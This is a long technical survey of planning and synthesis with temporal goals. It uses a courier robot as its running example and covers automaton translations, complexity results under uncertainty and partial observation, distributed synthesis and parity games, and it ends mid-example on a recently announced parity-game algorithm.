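Bacchus and Kabanza's planner TLPlan, from the 1990s, was one of the earliest practical methods. It used *progression*, which rewrites the goal after each action into a formula for the rest of the run, instead of explicitly constructing an automaton. For example, "*always not* (robot in office)" stays the same while the robot is elsewhere and becomes "false" as soon as it enters the office, so the planner can abandon that branch. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, describe Bacchus and Kabanza's work as perhaps the most influential on planning for temporal goals.

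Progression works less well for goals that the planner has to bring about. The goal "*Eventually* (parcel 1 in workshop)" stays the same after every action until the parcel arrives, so it doesn't help the planner choose between picking up the parcel and moving aimlessly around the building.

Progression can also produce many different formulas. When the courier enters the office, the office goal becomes "the whole goal, or parcel 1 in workshop in three steps". If it stays there for another step, the formula gains a third alternative, "in two steps". Progression keeps all the alternatives instead of choosing one, so each history leads to exactly one formula. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that this amounts to building a deterministic automaton implicitly, and that an LTLf goal may produce doubly exponentially many different formulas. In a predictable world, a planner can avoid this growth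 because a nondeterministic automaton is enough.

### Turning the goal into ordinary variables

Baier and McIlraith (2006), in *Planning with Temporally Extended Goals using Heuristic Search*, wanted to use fast planners that accept only final-state goals. These planners search heuristically, estimating how far each state is from the goal and exploring the promising ones first. Baier and McIlraith translate the goal formula into a nondeterministic automaton and add one variable to the world for each automaton state. The variable is true exactly when the automaton could be in that state after the run so far.

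For the office goal, this adds five variables to the courier's twelve. When the robot enters the office at step 3, the variables for "whole goal" and "three steps left" are both true. The variables track every possible guess at once, so the planner doesn't have to guess. The new goal is that the variable for "nothing due" is true at the end. But if the automaton has exponentially many states, the translated task has exponentially many variables.

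This can happen even for simple goals, such as visiting n rooms in any order. Baier and McIlraith avoid the problem by splitting the goal into one two-state automaton per room and requiring the planner to satisfy all of them, so the translation grows linearly with the number of rooms. Splitting also works whenever "and", "or" and "not" join separate temporal formulas, but it can't break up a single formula with deeply nested operators.

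Using the translation, the heuristic planner FF solved thirteen of sixteen goals for a robot that moves objects between rooms. TLPlan solved ten and ran out of memory on the other six. On the tenth goal, FF took 0.07 seconds and TLPlan took 17.52, but FF's plan had 32 actions and TLPlan's had only 14. Hand-written advice about where to search cut TLPlan's time to 0.40 seconds. FF ran out of memory on the three goals it failed, because it expands actions whose effects depend on conditions, and this takes too much memory when the conditions are large formulas.

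*Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* (Baier and McIlraith, 2006) extended the method to goals that mention "all" or "some" objects, such as "open all the doors, then deliver the objects, then close all the doors". On 64 problems about travel, package delivery and the robot, a version of FF solved 60 and TLPlan solved 35, even though TLPlan had extra advice. FF solved all 35 that TLPlan did and was at least a hundred times faster on 16 of them.

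The comparison is better evidence about heuristic search than about the translation. Baier and McIlraith acknowledge that TLPlan searches blindly apart from its pruning, and that they expected to beat it. They also had to write the goals themselves, because no standard benchmarks existed. The sizes of the automata are more useful for judging how much computation richer goals require. In the second set of tests, no automaton had more states than the size of its formula. Exponential growth is possible in the worst case, but none of the goals they considered natural came near it.

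The translation can also reveal that some goals are impossible before search begins. Suppose the robot starts in the depot and must go to the office whenever it is in the depot, and return to the depot whenever it is in the office. No finite run can satisfy this goal, and the automaton that Baier and McIlraith construct for such a goal has no accepting state.

### A fixed menu of temporal goals

PDDL3, the version of the standard planning language used at the 2006 International Planning Competition, took a more restrained approach. It offers a short list of constraints on a plan's course instead of a full temporal logic. Bonassi and colleagues give translations of these constraints into LTLf, some of which appear here in words:

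| Constraint | Meaning | Example for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| *always* φ | φ holds at every step | Never enter the office |
| *sometime* φ | φ holds at some step | Visit the workshop |
| *sometime-after* φ ψ | Whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or later | After any office visit, return to the depot |
| *sometime-before* φ ψ | φ may hold only if ψ held at an earlier step | Deliver parcel 1 before entering the office |
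| *at-most-once* φ | φ holds during at most one unbroken stretch | Make at most one visit to the office |

When φ and ψ are plain conditions on a state, each constraint in the table needs an automaton with only a few states. A planner can track each constraint separately, so the number of added variables grows in proportion to the number of constraints.

*On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) translates planning tasks with such constraints into tasks without them, which ordinary planners can solve. A planner can instead handle the constraints directly, which allows its search and heuristic to be tailored to them.

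### A translation that never blows up

Since planning with LTLf goals is in PSPACE and planning to reach a state is PSPACE-hard, some polynomial translation from the first problem to the second must exist. The general proof builds one from a Turing machine, but a planner would then have to simulate the machine cell by cell. *Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals* (Torres and Baier, 2015) gives a direct translation that is polynomial even in the worst case.

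*Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* (Baier, Camacho and colleagues, 2016) describes a construction that uses an alternating automaton, which can be in several states at once and accepts only if all of them lead to acceptance. The automaton has one state for each subformula, plus a final state that allows the run to end. For "φ and ψ", it must follow both parts. For "φ or ψ", it chooses one. For φ *until* ψ, it either checks ψ now, or checks φ now and carries the whole formula over to the next step. The claim in the paper's title conflicts with the 2EXPTIME-completeness result that De Giacomo and colleagues report for LTLf goals in nondeterministic worlds, but the construction doesn't depend on that claim.

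A formula with twenty subformulas therefore needs 21 automaton states, where an ordinary nondeterministic automaton might need about a million. The active states represent the formulas that must still be satisfied, and the planner can store them with one variable per subformula. But these variables record only one series of choices, so the planner has to make those choices itself. The translated task includes extra actions for this bookkeeping, and Bonassi and colleagues note that these actions make plans significantly longer.

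Torres and Baier compared their translation experimentally with the existing ones, which are exponential in the worst case. Theirs seemed to do much better on some classes of formulas, but it also had weaknesses. One reason may be that the exponential case rarely arises, as Baier and McIlraith's small automata suggest. If so, a translation that avoids it gains little on most goals and still makes plans longer.

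A later experiment supports the same conclusion. De Giacomo and colleagues tested LTLFOND2FOND, a tool that builds on both earlier translations, on an elevator that had to serve three to twenty passengers. The tool got stuck while translating the goal, before search began, and they suspected that its heavy bookkeeping was the cause. Their own translation, for goals stated about the past, scaled much further within the same limits of five minutes and four gigabytes of memory.

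### Why the heuristics lose their way

Any classical planner can accept a temporal goal once it has been translated into a final-state goal, but the planner's estimates may become less useful. Heuristics like FF's commonly ignore the negative effects of actions, so a variable that becomes true stays true in the estimate. This works reasonably well for delivering parcels but badly for "never enter the office", where the automaton's variable for "clean" starts out true and must stay true. Because the estimate ignores the effect that makes this variable false, a route through the office looks as good as any other. The planner detects the violation only when its search reaches a state where the robot has entered the office and no automaton state remains possible.

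Distance to the goal is harder to estimate for infinite runs, because they have no final state to measure to. Baier and McIlraith observe that a requirement to visit accepting states infinitely often can't directly guide a heuristic. A planner can instead look for a loop, using a second copy of the world's variables. It records the current state in the copy at the start of the loop, and its goal is to pass through an accepting state and return to the recorded one.

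If the courier records its state in the depot with the door open and still has to visit the workshop, it needs two actions, one to go there and one to come back. A heuristic that ignores negative effects counts only the first, because it treats the robot as still being in the depot after it leaves. On a longer patrol, the estimate at the start of the loop omits the whole return trip.

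## Reaching a state when outcomes are uncertain or hidden

Deciding whether a plan exists stays PSPACE-complete for temporal goals as long as every action has one known outcome. It can become much harder when the courier can't predict or can't see the results of its actions, even if the goal is only to reach a state.

Suppose the workshop door can jam. Pushing the closed door from the depot either opens it or jams it. A release button in the office opens a jammed door and otherwise does nothing. The courier is already carrying parcel 1, so it only has to get to the workshop. Only the courier's room and the door's condition (open, closed or jammed) matter, which gives nine states.

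If the courier sees the whole state after every action, it can follow a strategy instead of a fixed plan. It pushes the door, goes through if the door opens, and heads for the button if it jams. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of solution by how much they guarantee:

- A *weak* solution reaches the goal on at least one possible run.
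- A *strong* solution reaches the goal on every possible run.
- A *strong cyclic* solution may retry without limit, but the goal stays reachable from every situation it can lead to.

Pushing the door and hoping to walk through is a weak solution. A planner can search for weak solutions by treating each possible outcome as a separate action it can choose, which turns the problem back into ordinary planning. The strategy that uses the button is strong. If there were no button, and each shove might or might not free a jammed door, then shoving until the door opens would be a strong cyclic solution. If each shove has a one-in-ten chance of working, the courier is still stuck after fifty shoves about 0.5% of the time, and the probability of staying stuck forever is zero. An opponent who chose the outcomes could keep the door jammed indefinitely, so a strong cyclic solution is reliable only when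 outcomes are a matter of chance.

### Working backwards from the goal

A planner can find a strong solution by starting with the set of goal states and repeatedly adding any state that has an action whose outcomes are all already in the set.

| Round | State added | Action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Workshop, any door condition | None | Goal already reached |
| 1 | Depot, door open | Move to workshop | Workshop |
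| 2 | Office, door open | Move to depot | Depot, door open |
| 3 | Office, door jammed | Press button | Office, door open |
| 4 | Depot, door jammed | Move to office | Office, door jammed |
| 5 | Depot, door closed | Push door | Depot, door open or jammed |
| 6 | Office, door closed | Move to depot | Depot, door closed |

The courier starts in the depot with the door closed. The procedure does not reach this state until round 5, because pushing the door is safe only once the plan covers a jam. The round number is also the largest number of actions the courier might need, so the courier arrives after two to five actions. Without the button, the procedure would stop after round 2, proving that no strong solution exists.

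A planner can find strong cyclic solutions by elimination. It begins with all states, deletes those from which no path leads to the goal, then deletes every action that might lead to a deleted state, and repeats until nothing changes.

Both procedures add or delete something in every round, so they take time polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the number of variables. Plan existence is therefore in EXPTIME. Cimatti and colleagues implemented algorithms for all three kinds of solution in a planner called MBP, which represents large sets of states with formulas instead of listing them.

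### Why unpredictable outcomes cost exponential time

The program that solves predictable tasks in polynomial memory can discard each action after simulating it. When outcomes are uncertain, a strategy has a branch for every outcome, so a program that checks one branch must later return to the others. Branches can be exponentially long, and storing all the places to return to can take exponential memory.

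This suggests why the old method fails but doesn't rule out a better one. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) gives a direct proof of EXPTIME-hardness, which Littman first established in 1997. The proof uses a planning task to simulate an alternating Turing machine, whose control states may allow several next steps. In an *existential* state the machine accepts if at least one of these steps leads to acceptance, and in a *universal* state all of them must. The planning task has a separate action for each existential step, so the planner chooses among them. The universal steps are different outcomes of a single action, so the planner must be ready for all of them. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer showed in 1981 that alternating machines with polynomial memory solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME.

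An exponentially long computation doesn't fit in polynomial memory, but a planner can justify a claim about one without storing it. If the planner claims that a certain tape cell holds a certain symbol at time t, it must then state what that cell and its two neighbours held at time t − 1. An unpredictable outcome picks which of these three claims it must justify next. After t rounds, the remaining claim is about the input, and the task can check it directly. A false claim always depends on at least one false claim about the step before, so some series of outcomes leaves the planner with a false claim about the input. The task only has to record the time, the positions of the cells being checked and the claimed symbols, and numbers up to 2^n take about n bits each.

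### Acting without seeing anything

Now suppose the courier's sensors fail. The courier still knows that it starts in the depot with the door closed, but it can't tell whether the door jams. This is conformant planning. The plan can't branch without observations, so a solution is again a fixed list of actions that must work in every possible case.

Such a plan exists for the door: push it, go to the office, press the button, return to the depot and move to the workshop. The planner finds it by tracking the *belief state*, which is the set of all states the courier might be in:

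1. After the push, the door may be open or jammed.
2. After the move to the office, the same two possibilities remain.
3. After the button, the door is certainly open.
4. The last two moves are then safe.

The courier loses the chance to arrive in two actions, but it gains certainty about the door without ever looking at it.

Conformant planning is a search through belief states. Each action turns a belief state into exactly one belief state, so the search is predictable again. But n variables give 2^n states, and therefore 2^(2^n) sets of states. The nine-state door problem has 511 non-empty sets, and the original courier world, with 96 states, has about 7.9 × 10^28. Haslum and Jonsson show in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* that a shortest plan has at most 2^(2^n) actions, because it never repeats a belief state.

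The step-by-step guessing program still works, but it has to store a belief state instead of a state. With thirty variables, a state takes thirty bits, while a belief state can take 2^30 bits, or about 134 megabytes. The step counter also grows to 2^n bits for n variables. The program therefore needs exponential memory, and Haslum and Jonsson proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete.

Rintanen's version of the hardness proof uses uncertainty about the initial state to avoid storing the machine's whole tape. A planning task of polynomial size can't have a variable for each cell of an exponentially long tape, so it tracks a single "watched" cell, whose position is unknown at the start. At every step, the plan must specify the symbol under the machine's head. If the head is on the watched cell and the symbol is wrong, the next action can't be carried out and the plan fails. Any cell might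 be the watched one, so a plan that works in every case must specify the right symbol for every cell. The actions are deterministic, and only the initial state is uncertain.

The proof needs *conditional effects*, which change a variable only if some condition holds. For example, the button opens the door only if it is jammed. Haslum and Jonsson showed that if actions are predictable and have no conditional effects, plan existence is PSPACE-complete no matter how little the planner knows about the initial state. In that case, any sequence of actions either sets a variable to a known value or leaves it unchanged, and a planner can record this with one short entry per variable. They also showed that the problem is in PSPACE if plans are limited to polynomial length.

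### Seeing part of the state

If the button also jams an open door, the blind courier no longer has a plan. After it pushes the door, the door is either open or jammed, and pressing the button only swaps the two possibilities. If the office has a lamp that lights up when the door is jammed, the courier can reach the goal again. When it reaches the office, the lamp splits the belief state into two smaller ones, and the courier presses the button only if the lamp is lit.

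With partial observation, an action may lead to any of several belief states, depending on what the courier sees next. The planner can treat belief states as the states of a fully observed task and work backwards from the goal as before. This takes time polynomial in the number of belief states, and that number is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Rintanen proved that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete by combining the two earlier hardness arguments. The watched cell simulates an exponentially long tape, and unpredictable outcomes simulate the universal steps.

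For strong cyclic solutions, the proof must also prevent a plan from looping forever instead of finishing the computation. Rintanen makes the plan count its steps, up to a number with exponentially many binary digits. The task can't store all the digits, so it tracks one digit at an unknown position, and the plan fails if the count is wrong at that position.

Rintanen's results separate the two sources of difficulty. All entries are completeness results, and the initial state may be uncertain.

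| What the planner can observe | One outcome per action | Several outcomes per action |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2EXPTIME |

When information is hidden, a planner must track sets of possible states, called belief states, which adds an exponential to the memory needed. Unpredictable outcomes add branches that the planner can't choose between. Planning requires doubly exponential time only when both are present. If actions are predictable, observations only divide the initial possibilities among the branches, so the belief states on different branches never contain more states in total than the initial one. A planner can store them all in exponential memory. If actions are unpredictable, they can enlarge a belief state again after every observation, so this limit no longer holds.

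### Doubly exponential time for a simple goal

When outcomes are uncertain and partly hidden, planning can take doubly exponential time even if the only goals allowed are reachability goals. The goal in Rintanen's proof requires that the simulated machine accept and that the plan have counted correctly. As with any 2EXPTIME-hard problem, the lower bound doesn't depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

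LTL synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete, but with reachability goals the difficulty comes from the world. De Giacomo and colleagues describe fully observed planning for these goals as EXPTIME-complete in the size of the world but polynomial in the size of the goal. Planning with hidden information is also polynomial in the size of the goal, because a fixed world has a fixed number of belief states, however large, and a longer goal only makes each of them slower to test. A 2EXPTIME result is therefore not evidence of a rich goal language unless the world is fully observed or the analysis measures the goal's contribution separately.

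If the courier must succeed with probability 1, knowing the odds of each outcome makes little difference, because it matters only which outcomes are possible. If it only has to succeed with probability at least 0.9, for example, the problem remains EXPTIME-complete under full observation, as Rintanen recounts. Without full observation, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every input. The planner has to track a probability for each state instead of a set of states, and there are infinitely many ways to assign these probabilities. Longer plans may also keep raising the chance of success, so there is no general length at which a planner can stop searching. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) reports the same undecidability for a single player on a finite graph with a threshold of one half, so it doesn't result from describing the world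 compactly. Limiting plans to exponentially many steps makes the problem decidable again, and at most EXPSPACE-complete.

### Several agents that see different things

In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1990), the task is to construct one program for each of several processors so that together they satisfy a temporal specification whatever inputs arrive. The programs cooperate, and their designer knows all of them, but each receives only its own inputs. Pnueli and Rosner proved that the problem is undecidable for LTL specifications, even with only two processes that receive different inputs and can't communicate, as Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*.

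Berwanger, Kaiser and Puchala (2011), in *A Perfect-Information Construction for Coordination in Games*, credit the belief-state method for a single player to Reif and explain that it fails for two. What one player should do depends on what the other may have seen, which depends on what the other thinks the first may have seen, and so on.

*Information Tracking in Distributed Games* (Berwanger and Kaiser, 2010) contains a puzzle that shows how far this chain can go. In a version with bells, two couriers in separate rooms each hear one bell. The first courier's bell rings at step n, and the second's at step n or n + 1. Each courier then reports a number. The two numbers must be equal if the bells rang together, and the second courier's number must be one higher if the second bell rang later. If the second courier hears its bell at step 1, it must report 1.

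The first courier must also report 1 if its bell rings at step 1, because the bells may have rung together. The second must then report 2 if its bell rings at step 2, because the first courier's bell may have rung at step 1. By the same reasoning, each courier must report the exact step at which its bell rang. Each knows to within one step when the other's bell rang, but no fixed amount of memory is enough, because the bells may ring arbitrarily late.

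Berwanger and Kaiser then replace the number n with the nth configuration of a Turing machine, which each courier must write out symbol by symbol. If the bells ring together, the two configurations must match. If the second bell rings later, its configuration must follow from the other by one step of the machine. A finite automaton can check either condition by reading both outputs side by side, because successive configurations differ only near the machine's head. If halting counts as failure, the couriers have a winning strategy exactly when the machine runs forever. No algorithm can therefore decide whether the couriers have a winning strategy, because it would also solve the halting problem. Berwanger and Kaiser trace the underlying impossibility result to Peterson and Reif in 1979.

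The problem can be undecidable even when the goal is much simpler than the ones LTL allows. Hermanns, Krčál and Vester (2016), in *Distributed Synthesis in Continuous Time*, proved that it is undecidable whether two agents with different observations can reach a set of target states with probability 1. Their proof also sends each agent one signal, with the two signals arriving at the same step or one step apart, and tests whether the agents' outputs describe a machine's configurations. The same question is decidable for a single agent with partial observation, so adding the second agent makes it undecidable without any change to the goal language.

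Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments*, looked for the simplest specifications that cause this. They build on a theorem of Finkbeiner and Schewe, which says that distributed synthesis from LTL is decidable exactly when the connections between processes contain no *information fork*. In a fork, two processes each receive information that the other can't work out. Chatterjee and colleagues found:

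- With one *eventually* and no *next* inside another *next*, synthesis is still undecidable whenever there is a fork.
- With one *always* in place of *eventually*, it is undecidable if a third process receives the information that the fork divides. It is decidable in exponential memory if every process communicates only with the environment and no two share an input.
- Without *next*, a class of specifications that combines *always*, *eventually* and *always eventually* is decidable for all arrangements of processes. The problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

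The operator *next* matters so much because these specifications have to describe the world as well as the goal, and *next* links each step to the following one. Without it, every requirement in this class concerns a single step, so the processes can meet each requirement with a fixed table of responses and cycle through the tables. In a planning task, actions already link the steps, so plain reachability was enough for Hermanns and colleagues.

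Letting the agents communicate doesn't necessarily make synthesis decidable. Bollig and colleagues studied two processes that send each other all the information they have in every round, where at least one of the two messages always arrives. Synthesis from LTL is undecidable in this setting, because a sender may not learn whether its latest message arrived. They also showed that, for any pattern of message loss that a finite automaton can describe, synthesis is decidable exactly when the processes can repeatedly agree on a common value within a bounded number of rounds. They checked both results in the proof assistant Lean.

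Even when a synthesis problem is undecidable, a tool can list finite-state programs one after another and check each against the specification, as Namjoshi, Thakkar and Trefler note in *Modular Synthesis of Reactive Programs*. This search eventually finds a solution if one exists, but may never end if none does. Their own method looks only for programs with a modular correctness proof and requires all processes to follow the same pattern. For a protocol that gives processes exclusive access to a shared resource, it found a solution for 42 processes in about 17 minutes, while a search without these restrictions handled only seven.

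## Temporal goals against an adversarial environment

Suppose a stranger controls the door between the depot and the workshop, and the courier has this goal: if the door is open infinitely often, visit both rooms infinitely often. This task combines an LTL goal with unpredictable outcomes, and in the worst case the combination is harder than either alone:

| Goal language | One known outcome per action | Unpredictable outcomes, whole state visible |
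|---|---|---|
| Reaching a state | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

LTL therefore adds an exponential in the second column but not in the first. The courier must act before it knows what the stranger will do later, and with an LTL goal, whether an action leads to success can depend on what the stranger then does.

### Church's problem

The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957. A circuit receives an endless stream of inputs and must produce an output for each one before the next arrives. Church wanted an algorithm that takes a specification of the circuit's behaviour and constructs a circuit that meets it, whatever the inputs.

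Finkbeiner illustrates the problem with an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two clients may use a shared resource such as a communication bus. In LTL, its specification has three parts:

- *always not* (grant 1 and grant 2);
- *always* (request 1 implies *eventually* grant 1);
- *always* (request 2 implies *eventually* grant 2).

Finkbeiner gives a five-state machine that responds to requests as they come in. A simpler machine also meets the specification by ignoring the requests and alternating grants between the two clients forever. The specification allows grants that nobody requested, so a synthesis algorithm may return either machine.

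A specification can be impossible to meet even if every stream of inputs has a suitable stream of outputs. Suppose the courier carries a lamp, with the goal *always* (lamp lit if and only if *next* (door open)). For any sequence of door positions, some sequence of lamp signals satisfies this formula. But no strategy guarantees it, because the stranger can look at the lamp and then set the door to contradict it. A specification is *satisfiable* if some run satisfies it and *realizable* if some strategy satisfies it against every possible environment, so the lamp goal is satisfiable but not realizable.

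Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as a game. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs and then the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies the specification. An algorithm can determine which player has a winning strategy, and a finite-state machine can always carry out a winning strategy for that player. If the specification is unrealizable, the algorithm produces a strategy for the environment instead.

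Whether a goal is realizable can depend on who moves first. In some versions of the game, the system moves first in each round. Even *always* (lamp lit if and only if door open) is then unrealizable, because the courier has to set the lamp before it sees whether the door is open.

Büchi and Landweber wrote specifications in monadic second-order logic, whose formulas can be nonelementarily shorter than the equivalent automata. In 1989, Pnueli and Rosner showed how to synthesize systems from LTL formulas in doubly exponential time.

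### Why the system cannot rely on guesses

In a predictable world, a planner can search with a nondeterministic automaton because it controls everything that happens after a guess. Against a stranger, the same method can give wrong answers. Consider the goal

(*eventually always* door shut) or (*always eventually* door open).

Every run satisfies this goal, since the door either opens infinitely often or stays shut from some point on. But one nondeterministic automaton for the goal starts by guessing which of the two will happen. If the courier has to make this guess as part of its first move, the stranger can then falsify it by opening the door again and again or by shutting it for good. The courier would therefore lose a game played on this automaton, even though it can't fail to meet the goal itself. Letting the stranger make the guesses doesn't help, because the stranger would guess wrong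 on purpose.

A deterministic automaton avoids the problem because it leaves nothing to guess. For finite runs, the usual construction tracks the set of states the nondeterministic automaton could be in and accepts if the last set contains an accepting state. For infinite runs, these sets don't contain enough information to determine acceptance.

A nondeterministic automaton for the first half of the goal, *eventually always* (door shut), needs two states, *waiting* and *settled*. It starts in *waiting* and may stay there for any number of steps. At any step when the door is shut, it may move to *settled*, which amounts to guessing that the door will never open again. If the door does open, the guess was wrong and that run ends. The automaton accepts if some run visits *settled* infinitely often.

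Now suppose the stranger alternates between opening and shutting the door forever. After each shut step, the set of possible states is {*waiting*, *settled*}, and after each open step it is {*waiting*}. The state *settled* appears in the set infinitely often, but each time it comes from a new guess that fails one step later. If the deterministic automaton accepted whenever *settled* appeared infinitely often, it would accept this run, which violates the goal.

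No deterministic automaton with a Büchi condition can recognize this goal. Suppose one could. The stranger keeps the door shut until the automaton visits an accepting state, which must happen eventually because a run on which the door stays shut from some point on meets the goal. The stranger then opens the door once, shuts it, and waits for the next accepting state. If the stranger repeats this forever, the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often and so accepts the run. But the door also opens infinitely often, so the automaton should reject it.

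McNaughton showed in 1966 that an equivalent deterministic automaton always exists if it can use a more expressive acceptance condition. The most convenient one for games is the *parity condition*. Each state has a numerical priority, and the automaton accepts if the highest priority it visits infinitely often is even. For *eventually always* (door shut), two states are enough, *open* with priority 1 and *shut* with priority 0. If the door keeps opening, the highest recurring priority is 1, and the automaton rejects. If the door stays shut from some point on, only 0 recurs, and the automaton accepts.

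Making the automaton deterministic can make it much larger. In 1988, Safra found a construction that turns a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with m states into a deterministic automaton with 2^(O(m log m)) states, and Michel proved that this growth is optimal. Piterman later adapted Safra's construction to produce a parity automaton directly.

### From a formula to a strategy

The full algorithm for a formula of length n has five steps:

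1. Translate the formula into a nondeterministic automaton with about 2^n states, one for each set of formulas still to be satisfied.
2. Turn this into a deterministic parity automaton with about 2^(2^n) states and about 2^n priorities. (Safra's construction gives an exponent closer to n × 2^n, but the total is still doubly exponential.)
3. Build a game on the automaton's states. In each round, the environment chooses inputs, the system chooses outputs, and the automaton moves to its next state.
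4. Determine who wins this *parity game*. The system wins a play if the highest recurring priority is even.
5. If the system wins, convert its winning strategy into a finite-state machine.

Leaving out the office, the deterministic automaton for the courier's goal of visiting both rooms only has to track which room the courier must visit next. A step on which the courier reaches that room gets priority 2, and the other room then becomes the next one. Any other step gets priority 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut. Suppose the courier starts in the depot, has to reach the workshop next, and goes through the door whenever it finds it open. If the stranger opens the door infinitely often, priority 2 recurs and the courier wins. If the stranger eventually leaves the door shut, only 0 recurs and the courier still wins. A courier that stays in the depot while the door keeps opening loses,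 because priority 1 occurs infinitely often and 2 never occurs again.

In a parity game, the winner always has a strategy that depends only on the current position in the game graph. The system therefore needs to store only the automaton's state, along with the state of the world if the task describes one. This can still take an enormous amount of memory, because the automaton can have doubly exponentially many states.

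The size of the world contributes much less to this growth. If the building gets bigger but the formula stays fixed, the automaton and the number of priorities don't change. With v variables, the game has at most a constant times 2^v points, and solving a game with a fixed number of priorities takes time polynomial in the number of points. Domain complexity is therefore EXPTIME-complete, as it is for the goal of reaching a state, and the second exponential comes from the length of the formula.

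### A system that must remember a set of words

Determinization can produce automata that are larger than necessary, so the size of the automaton in step 2 doesn't prove that the system needs that much memory. A simple example proves that it does. At each step, the environment sends a word of n bits. At some point, it marks one word as a query, and the system must immediately answer "yes" if the same word appeared earlier and must not answer "yes" if it didn't. With n = 3, after the words 101, 001 and 101, the system must answer "yes" to the query 001 but not to the query 111.

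The LTL formula has to compare the query with every earlier word without listing all 2^n possible words. It does this one bit at a time. Let *match* stand for the condition that, for each i from 1 to n,

bit i is true if and only if *eventually* (query and bit i).

If the environment makes exactly one query, then at any earlier step "*eventually* (query and bit i)" is true exactly when bit i of the query is true. So *match* holds at an earlier step exactly when the word sent at that step equals the query. The full specification says that if there is exactly one query, then

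*eventually* (query and yes) if and only if *eventually* (*match* and *next eventually* query).

The part "*next eventually* query" restricts the comparison to words sent before the query. The condition for exactly one query is also short: *eventually* query, and *always* (query implies *next always not* query). Each additional bit adds one line to *match*, so the formula's length grows in proportion to n.

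To answer correctly, the system must remember exactly which words have appeared. Suppose two different sets of words left it in the same memory state. Some word belongs to one set but not the other. If the environment queries that word, the system gives the same answer in both cases, and one of the answers is wrong. The system therefore needs a separate memory state for each possible set of words:

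| Bits per word | Possible words | Sets of words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1024, or about 1.8 × 10^308 |

A nondeterministic automaton needs far fewer states, about two thousand for ten-bit words, because it can guess the query at the start and then record only whether that word has appeared. Guessing works because the automaton accepts if any guess succeeds, but a real system gets only one chance to answer.

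These figures count memory states, which a program doesn't have to list one by one. For ten-bit words, a program of a few lines can keep a table with one true-or-false entry per word, which takes 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes. The example shows that a strategy written out as a finite-state machine may have to be doubly exponentially large. It doesn't show that deciding whether a strategy exists is hard, and here one obviously exists. The binary counter illustrated the same difference for plans.

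### Why the decision itself is hard

To show that deciding realizability is 2EXPTIME-hard, the proof turns an arbitrary computation into an LTL specification. Like Rintanen's EXPTIME-hardness proof, it uses alternating Turing machines, but it gives them exponential memory. Such machines solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME.

The system has to write out an accepting computation of such a machine, one tape cell per step. A configuration has 2^n cells, and with each symbol the system also writes the cell's address as an n-bit number. When the machine has to make a choice that only needs one successful option, the system chooses. When all options must succeed, the environment chooses. The specification requires that:

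- the first configuration contains the machine's input;
- the addresses count up from 0 to 2^n − 1 and then start again;
- each configuration follows from the one before by the chosen step;
- the machine eventually accepts.

The third condition is hard to express briefly. A cell and its counterpart in the next configuration are 2^n steps apart, so linking them with a chain of *next* operators would make the formula exponentially long. The specification therefore also allows the environment, once during the game, to *challenge* the cell that the system has just written. The formula then picks out the cell with the same address in the previous configuration by comparing the addresses bit by bit, just as *match* compares words. It also picks out the two neighbouring cells. The symbols in these three cells and the chosen step determine what the challenged cell should contain, and the system loses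 if the cell contains anything else.

The system writes each cell before it finds out whether the environment will challenge that cell, so the environment can challenge any wrong symbol and win. To be sure of winning, the system must write the whole computation correctly, which is possible for every sequence of the environment's choices exactly when the machine accepts. Since the formula has polynomial length, LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-hard, so no exponential-time algorithm can solve it.

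Rintanen's proof for partly observed planning also relies on checking a single cell of an exponentially long tape, but the planner doesn't know which one. In LTL synthesis, the system sees everything that has happened, but it can't know which cell the environment will challenge later, so the environment's future choice has the same effect as hidden information.

### Parity games from 1991 to 2026

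The fourth step of the algorithm, solving the parity game, was an open problem for decades. In a general parity game, a token moves along the arrows of a finite graph. Each point has a priority and belongs to one of two players, Even or Odd, who chooses the next arrow whenever the token is there. Even wins if the highest recurring priority is even, and otherwise Odd wins.

A winning strategy is short because it only has to specify one arrow for each of the winner's points. Once it is fixed, only the loser has choices left, and a program can quickly check whether any remaining loop has a highest priority that favours the loser. A winning strategy for Even is therefore a short proof that Even wins, and one for Odd is a short proof that Even loses. This puts the problem in both NP and coNP, the class of problems for which a "no" answer has a short proof. Few natural problems are in both classes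 but have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

In 1991, Emerson and Jutla asked whether parity games have a polynomial-time algorithm. The first algorithms took exponential time, and subexponential ones followed in the early 2000s. In 2017, Calude, Jain and colleagues found a *quasipolynomial* algorithm. For N points and k priorities, its running time is N^(log k), up to small changes in the exponent.

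In November 2025, van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, announced a polynomial-time algorithm that takes on the order of n²(n + m) steps for n points and m arrows. The algorithm repeatedly looks for a region that one player is certain to win, assigns it to that player and removes it from the graph. But it can assign a region to the wrong player, as this small game shows:

| Point | Priority | Possible next points |
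|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | D |
| B | 3 | A or C (Even chooses) |
| C | 2 | B |
| D | 1 | E |
| E | 1 | D |

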